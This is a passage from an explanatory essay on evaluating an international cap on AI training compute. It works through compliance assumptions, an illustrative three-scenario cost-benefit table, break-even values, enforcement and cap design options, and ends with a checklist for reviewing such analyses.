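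An estimate can also go wrong by counting benefits and costs for different populations, since a catastrophe prevented by an American cap would mostly have harmed people outside the US. An analyst may count the whole world or only Americans, but under the EPA's principle, an analyst who counts a group's benefits should also count its costs. If the 100 in benefits includes lives saved in India, the 60 in costs should include what Indian customers lose when they can't use the forbidden models.

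### The same dispute in ethics

Rule consequentialists in moral philosophy face a version of this problem. They judge an act by whether the best set of moral rules would allow it, and they judge a set of rules by the consequences of people accepting it. They therefore have to specify what share of people accept the rules, because a rule that works well when everyone accepts it may be useless or dangerous when a tenth of people don't.

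In his 2000 book *Ideal Code, Real World*, Brad Hooker assesses rules by what would happen if about 90% of people in each new generation accepted them. He admits that any precise figure is somewhat arbitrary. He stops short of 100% because if everyone accepted the best rules, society would hardly need rules for deterring, punishing or reforming wrongdoers, and the theory would offer little guidance on how to treat them. Costing a cap at full compliance can have the same weakness, making inspectors look worthless. Hooker also counts the cost of teaching people the rules, much as an analyst counts the cost of enforcement.

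Michael Ridge argued in 2006 against choosing any single level of acceptance. A set of rules could be best at 90% and do terribly at 80%, and Hooker's test would not detect this. Ridge would calculate the expected value of the rules at every level from 0% to 100% and take the average. This avoids an arbitrary number, but it gives equal weight to a level that probably will occur and one that almost certainly never will.

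Holly Smith proposed in 2010 that sets of rules should instead be compared at whatever level of acceptance suits each set best. In the same article, she argued that all three versions of rule utilitarianism, including her own, face problems serious enough to leave no workable form of the theory. Kevin Tobia surveyed the three approaches in 2013 and suggested a fourth, which takes into account how likely each level of acceptance is.

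These methods give very different results for the example cap. The table treats acceptance as compliance, keeps enforcement at 5 throughout, and rounds the benefit to the nearest ten when one run is enough. For Tobia's method, it treats 70% as certain.

| Method | Net if harm adds up | Net if one run is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Hooker: 90% acceptance | 31 | 1 |
| Ridge: average of all levels | 15 | −15 |
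| Smith: the most favourable level | 35 | 35 |
| Tobia: likely levels | 23 | −27 |

When harm accumulates across runs, all four methods favour the cap. When a single run is enough to cause the harm, Smith's method strongly favours the cap, Hooker's is almost neutral, and the other two weigh against it. The dispute over which rate to assume therefore matters most for the catastrophic risks that motivate most supporters of a cap.

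The comparison with public policy is imperfect. A person can accept a rule against lying and still lie, so 90% acceptance doesn't mean 90% compliance. Hooker also thinks people should follow his moral code even if most of their neighbours don't, although its duty to prevent disasters can override the other rules. A legislature, by contrast, can estimate how many developers will obey a cap, pay for more inspectors if too few will, and repeal the cap if it fails.

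For that purpose, Tobia's approach is the most useful of the four because only it uses evidence about what people will do. Hooker's 90% may be sensible for a moral code that parents teach to every generation, but it would be an odd assumption about five companies with billions of dollars at stake. Tobia's approach shares a weakness with expected-compliance costing, in that a good rule looks worse when people are determined to reject it.

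### What to publish

A government should use the expected-compliance figure to decide whether to adopt a cap, because it estimates what the cap would do. The analyst should still publish the full-compliance figure beside it. That figure shows what the law requires of the industry, and it doesn't change when a developer threatens to disobey. Within each figure, the costs and benefits must rest on the same assumption about who complies.

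The difference between the two figures limits how much more it is worth spending on enforcement. If harm adds up across runs, the example cap is worth 35 at full compliance and 23 at 70%, so perfect enforcement would justify spending at most 12 more. If one run is enough to cause the harm, the difference is 62, and a much larger inspectorate might be worth paying for. If the full-compliance figure is the lower of the two, as it was when the three evaders' losses from stopping exceeded the harm they would do, the government should consider loosening the rule instead of enforcing it harder.

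Readers who doubt the 70% compliance figure can use a break-even figure, which the EPA calls a switch point. The example cap needs 12.5% compliance to cover its costs if each forbidden run adds to the harm, but about 90% if one run is enough to cause all of it. If compliance is between 35% and 85%, the range suggested earlier for a large developer, the cap's benefits would exceed its costs across the whole range in the first case and fall short across the whole range in the second. Finding out how likely a single forbidden run is to cause a catastrophe would therefore be more useful than further research on compliance, which would not settle whether to adopt this cap.

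The EPA advises against publishing a separate total for every disputed assumption because the number of totals grows quickly. Three uncertain inputs with two values each produce eight totals. Two main figures are enough, and the analyst can test the other assumptions one at a time below them. The analyst should also state what the compliance percentage measures, so that readers can check that the costs and benefits match.

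## A worked evaluation of a cap

Suppose the US, China and the main chip-producing countries agree to ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP for three years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes the same limit. Companies declare their data centres, inspectors visit them, and the limit doesn't change. No such agreement exists, so every input to the calculation is illustrative. An analyst evaluating a real cap would replace each input with an estimate based on evidence.

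### Three scenarios

All amounts are in billions of dollars over the three years.

With near-full compliance, every developer capable of a dangerous run obeys, and the cap prevents harm worth 100. With one hidden programme, a member state secretly trains above the limit while everyone else obeys. This halves the benefit but hardly changes the compliance cost, because the other developers still forgo the models they would have trained above the limit.

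Under open defection, a major state abandons the cap and trains openly. The benefit is negative because compliant developers lose part of their lead to a less careful one. The compliance cost falls to 40 because the defecting state's developers no longer give anything up.

| Scenario | Probability | Benefit | Compliance cost | Enforcement | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-full compliance | 35% | 100 | 60 | 5 | 35 |
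| One hidden programme | 45% | 50 | 58 | 5 | −13 |
| Open defection by a major state | 20% | −20 | 40 | 5 | −65 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 53.5 | 55.1 | 5 | −6.6 |

The expected benefit is 0.35 × 100 + 0.45 × 50 − 0.20 × 20, or 53.5. The same weights give an expected compliance cost of 55.1. After subtracting enforcement costs, the cap produces a net loss of 6.6, whereas it would produce a net gain of 35 if everyone complied.

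Open defection is the least likely scenario, but it lowers the average the most, by 13 compared with about 6 for a hidden programme.

### Replacing the illustrative inputs

| Input | Illustrative value | Evidence that would replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hidden programme | 45% | A list of states with spare chips, their motives, and trials of detection methods |
| Chance of open defection | 20% | Intelligence on what leaders believe about AI risk, and signs that they are preparing to leave |
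| Benefit with near-full compliance | 100 | Forecasts of dangerous models with and without the cap, and measurements of how far safety research reduces risk |
| Benefit despite a hidden programme | 50 | The largest site a state could hide, and what it could train in three years |
| Effect of the cap after defection | −20 | The lead that obedient developers would lose, and how careful the defector is |
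| Compliance costs | 60, 58 and 40 | Developers' accounts, and what customers would pay for better models |
| Enforcement cost | 5 | Budgets of existing inspectorates, and quotations for equipment |

Current evidence could justify raising or lowering several of these values. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of rated speed, even a site with 10,000 would perform about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP in three years, or 38 times the cap. If a model trained with that much compute were dangerous, a benefit of 50 would be too high.

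But a hidden programme might also matter less than that. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a three-year pause between two countries in which the weaker one cheats from the first day. The cheat overtakes the stronger country's frozen models, but the stronger country is still the first to build AI that outperforms top human experts, about four months after the pause ends. The harm therefore depends on whether the cheat can do something decisive with a temporary lead.

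Governments' beliefs about the danger may affect their chance of defecting more than their promises do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium becomes possible when the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefits of geopolitical supremacy. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a model of two competing firms. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk of disaster, the pace of safety progress and the firms' current earnings are low, and pacing is the only stable outcome when they are high. In between, the firms could settle on either. Pacing becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while before releasing them.

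Compliance costs are easier to estimate because companies keep accounts. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that when a developer slows its research, customers wait longer both for better models and for the chips that the developer would have freed for them by finishing. A cap could instead free chips for customers immediately, and an analyst should subtract the value of that extra service from the 60. That value depends on whether chips installed for training suit customers' needs. Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" but warns that it may end up holding infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

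### Break-even compliance

Keep the chance of defection at 20% and let p be the probability of near-full compliance. A hidden programme then has probability 0.8 − p, and the cap breaks even when:

35p − 13 × (0.8 − p) − 65 × 0.2 = 0

The answer is p = 0.4875, or about 49%. Near-full compliance would have to become 14 percentage points more likely than in the first table, and a hidden programme 14 points less likely.

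Reducing the chance of open defection raises the net benefit more than reducing the chance of a hidden programme. Moving one percentage point of probability from open defection to near-full compliance adds 1 to the net benefit, while moving a point from a hidden programme adds 0.48. If the other two scenarios kept their relative odds, the cap would break even once the chance of open defection fell to 11%.

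If the chance of defection exceeded 35%, the cap would lose money even if hidden programmes were impossible. An analyst who expects a major state to defect should therefore address that before improving the inspections.

### Buying more enforcement

Suppose governments double the enforcement budget to 10, and the probabilities move to 55% for near-full compliance, 35% for a hidden programme and 10% for defection. The expected benefit rises to 70.5 and the compliance cost to 57.3, so the net benefit after enforcement spending is 3.2. The extra 5 of spending raises the net benefit by 9.8, enough to make the cap worth adopting.

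All of that improvement comes from the assumed shift in probabilities. If the money achieved just over a third of that shift, the larger budget would pay for itself, but the cap would still be worse than no cap. For the cap to break even, the money would need to achieve 78% of the shift.

About two-thirds of the gain from the extra spending comes from halving the chance of open defection, which inspectors can't prevent. If the extra inspectors only cut the chance of a hidden programme from 45% to 35% and left the chance of open defection at 20%, the net would be −6.8, slightly worse than if the government had not spent the 5.

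An analyst who assumes such a shift should be able to explain how it happens. Governments could test this for hidden programmes with trials in which one team hides chips and another searches for them on different budgets. Defection is much harder to test. The best evidence is probably how governments have responded to credible threats of sanctions or lost supplies in the past, but those cases may be a poor guide to a state that expects AI to give it a decisive advantage.

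Gan's model shows how enforcement might deter a secret breakout from an agreement in which two countries stop improving their AI models but continue safety research. In illustrative units, a country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a breakout that goes unanswered, and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and the race resumes. At a 32% chance of timely discovery, a breakout is worth 2.5 on average, the same as cooperating, so the country gains nothing by trying one.

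A fairly low chance of discovery can therefore deter a calculating government. But a government that broke out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that rate to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country in the example would agree to pay for. A monitoring budget large enough to deter cheating may be far too small to stop a government that cheats anyway, so the analyst should forecast deterrence and prevention separately.

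Deterrence also weakens with time in this model. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time the weaker country would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. This leaves its rival less time to notice and respond. Gan calculates that cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8, and if monitoring cost twice as much, cooperation would never begin.

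These dates depend on national values that Gan chose for illustration, and he models a pause on all capability research rather than a compute cap. The mechanism would still apply to a cap that lets companies accumulate chips. A single 20% chance of defection for all three years is probably too simple, and a better forecast would make the chance higher in the third year than in the first.

### Inputs that can change the sign

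A result of −6.6 is small compared with the amounts used to calculate it. The table gives the value of each input at which the cap breaks even, holding the others fixed.

| Input | Value used | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Value of delay, which sets the benefit in the first two scenarios | 100 and 50 | About 112 and 56 |
| Benefit despite a hidden programme alone | 50 | 65 |
| All compliance costs | 60, 58 and 40 | About 12% lower |
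| Effect of the cap after defection | −20 | +13 |
| Enforcement cost | 5 | None: the net is −1.6 even at zero |

Nobody can estimate the value of delay to within 12%, so we can conclude only that this cap roughly breaks even. Reporting "−6.6" alone would suggest far more precision than the inputs allow.

Varying the harm from defection mainly weakens the case for the cap. Even with no such harm, the net would be −2.6. Raising the harm from 20 to 100 would make the net negative even if there were no hidden programmes. The better-enforced version, with its net of 3.2, would also fall below zero if the harm exceeded 52.

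**The value of delay** depends on what people do with the time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a developer that has to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe near 1% without finishing more than a year late. In his scenario, unrestricted development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A policy of doing safety research first cuts this to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no division of compute could meet both limits. Gan notes that nobody has measured this productivity, and his risk figures come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

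The months may not be equally valuable either. In Gan's two-country model, the risk of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% after a one-year joint pause, 7% after two years and 2.3% after three. The first two years of the pause provide 94% of the three-year reduction. If the imaginary cap followed the same pattern and its costs accrued evenly, ending it after two years would turn the loss of 6.6 into a gain of about 10.

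That calculation assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the slower country's development stays dangerous after that, the same two-year pause leaves a 79% risk. This assumption therefore matters more than any compliance rate in this example.

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that delay also leads to deaths, because a safe superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of the 170,000 people who die every day. At that rate, about 186 million people die in three years, a little over 2% of the world's population. If superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, a three-year delay would have to reduce the risk of human extinction by more than two percentage points to save as many existing people. The compliance cost of 60 doesn't include these deaths.

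Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Someone who also counts future generations could justify a much longer delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. Bostrom also thinks a pause is most useful late, when researchers can test a system that is nearly ready, and that pausing too early could make people less willing to pause again. On his view, the analyst should compare a cap that starts now with one that starts later.

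The main calculation treats the benefit and the probabilities as unrelated, but governments might comply better if AI proved more dangerous. Suppose a dangerous world and a safe world are equally likely. In the dangerous world, all the benefits and harms in the first table double, and the probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%. In the safe world, the cap prevents nothing, and the probabilities are 20%, 50% and 30%. Every average still matches the first table, but the net is now +7.9 because compliance is higher in the dangerous world, where the cap matters most. This gain would shrink or disappear if governments misjudged which world they were in.

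### What the average hides

Suppose the harm is a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion and has a 2% probability without a cap. A benefit of 100 then means one percentage point less risk. The imaginary cap cuts the probability to 1% with near-full compliance and 1.5% with a hidden programme, but raises it to 2.2% after defection. A stricter cap might do better when everyone complies and much worse when a major state leaves.

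| Scenario | Chance of catastrophe, imaginary cap | Chance of catastrophe, stricter cap |
|---|---|---|
| Near-full compliance | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| One hidden programme | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Open defection | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| Average | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The averages are almost the same, but the stricter cap has a one-in-five chance of raising the risk by three-quarters. A government that cares most about avoiding the worst outcome would prefer the imaginary cap, and it could learn this only from the separate rows.

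The imaginary cap has an average net value of −6.6, but it still cuts the overall chance of catastrophe by about a quarter. A government might accept a small expected loss in return for that reduction, just as people buy fire insurance although they expect to pay more in premiums than they get back.

These results depend on the dollar value assigned to the catastrophe. At $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the same probabilities would give an expected benefit of 535, and the compliance costs would hardly matter. Human extinction may have no sensible price, so the analyst should publish the change in probability alongside the dollar figure and let readers apply their own values.

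### Changing the design

Governments can also modify this cap. The table lists six changes, each with an illustrative cost, and shows what each must achieve to keep the net no worse than −6.6. The calculations assume that any probability removed from a bad scenario moves to near-full compliance.

| Change | Extra cost | What it must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Larger margin below the dangerous level | 9.2 (compliance costs rise by a sixth) | 16% more benefit in the first two scenarios |
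| Scheduled reductions | 4.6 (the same rise, phased in) | 8% more benefit in the first two scenarios |
| Wider chip registration | 2 | 4 points less chance of a hidden programme |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 0.5 | 1 point less chance of a hidden programme |
| Agreed responses to violations | 3 | 3 points less chance of defection |
| Exit clause | None at first | No more than 11 points of extra defection |

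Scher and colleagues recommend a conservative limit, with a **margin** below the estimated dangerous level, because nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous model needs. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the margin has to be 27-fold to last three years. For a dangerous level of 10^26 FLOP today, that means a cap of about 4 × 10^24 instead of 10^25. A sudden advance could use up much of that margin early. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2. The margin also requires those who comply to give up models that may be harmless, starting on the first day.

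**Scheduled reductions** would spread that burden over time. The limit could start at 10^25 FLOP, fall to 3.3 × 10^24 after a year and to 1.1 × 10^24 after two. Developers would know the dates in advance and have more freedom in the early years. If algorithms improved more slowly than expected, however, developers would give up safe models unnecessarily. Each cut would also bring smaller companies under the cap, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as more actors become able to break it. The cap probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress enough to make the reductions unnecessary, since *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow it dramatically.

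Wider **chip registration** makes it harder to assemble a hidden site. Scher and colleagues point out that the risk comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, in response to the objection that new chips will soon outnumber old ones. Much of the burden would fall on owners with no interest in frontier AI. Scher and colleagues' draft would require monitoring of three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building, which could include a university department's machines. Owners would have to file reports, admit inspectors and accept some risk that commercial secrets leak.

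**Rewards for whistleblowers** look cheap because the payment is a transfer. If a reward doubled each employee's yearly chance of reporting a hidden site from 1% to 2%, which is a guess, the chance of at least one report a year from a team of 20 would rise from 18% to 33%. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict, so a programme could contact many of them directly. Companies that comply would have to answer mistaken or malicious reports, and some might respond by telling their staff less.

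**Agreeing on responses in advance** saves time after a violation. In Gan's model, cooperation lasts until month 18.9 if a country can restart its own programme as soon as it discovers a breakout, but only until month 10.9 if restarting takes two months. Governments would avoid part of that delay if they had already settled what evidence is enough to act on and who does what. But they would have to accept losses from any sanctions they impose and give up some freedom to judge each case. They would also have to keep chips and staff ready to restart, which would make it easier for them to break the cap themselves.

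An **exit clause** limits the damage if a major state defects. Suppose it lets the others leave quickly, so that the harm from defection falls from 20 to 5 and the compliance cost from 40 to 20. The net then rises from −6.6 to +0.4. But a legal way out might also encourage governments to leave. If the clause shifted even one percentage point from near-full compliance to defection, the net would turn negative again, although the clause would still be better than none until the shift reached about 11 points. Compliant developers would have to plan for a cap that could end at short notice, and a rival could demand concessions by threatening to leave.

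A fixed end date has some of the same advantages and addresses Bostrom's worry that a brief moratorium could harden into a permanent ban. Scher and colleagues would instead keep the restrictions until certain conditions are met, such as a several-year record of solving alignment problems. That protects better against ending too early, but those who comply can't know how long the restrictions will last.

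These changes overlap, so an analyst can't add up their effects. For example, registration and whistleblowers may expose the same hidden site. The analyst should recalculate the whole table for each package the government is considering.

### Judging someone else's evaluation

OMB's withdrawn 2023 circular told agencies that "you cannot conduct a good regulatory analysis according to a formula". A reader can still check a few things fairly quickly:

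1. Find the exact rule, including what counts as training, whom it binds and when it ends.
2. Look at the baseline. It should include other policies and any pauses that developers would have made anyway.
3. Check that the authors separate states that never join, parties that cheat in secret and parties that defect openly.
4. Trace each probability to its evidence. If it is a judgment, the authors should give a range and their reasons.
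5. Recalculate the total, using the same compliance forecast for the costs and the benefits.
6. Compare the break-even values with the ranges the authors consider plausible. If they overlap, the sign of the result is uncertain.
7. Look for the chance of catastrophe in every scenario as well as the average.
8. See whether the authors compared other designs, including a shorter cap and a later one. They should rank them by net benefit, since OMB warns that the ratio of benefits to costs can mislead.
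9. Find out who pays, including small chip owners and people who would have benefited from the delayed models.

Some faults should make a reader distrust the result straight away:

- The authors give a precise net benefit without a range.
- They quote a compliance rate without saying whether it is a share of developers, chips or harm.
- They assume that more enforcement spending raises compliance but don't explain how.
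- They count on detection equipment that nobody has built.
- They treat one violation as total failure without estimating how dangerous a single run would be.
- Every uncertain input happens to favour the conclusion they wanted.
- They test only inputs that can't change the answer. In the example above, varying the cost of enforcement between 0 and 10 would leave the net negative every time, and the result would look much more certain than it is.
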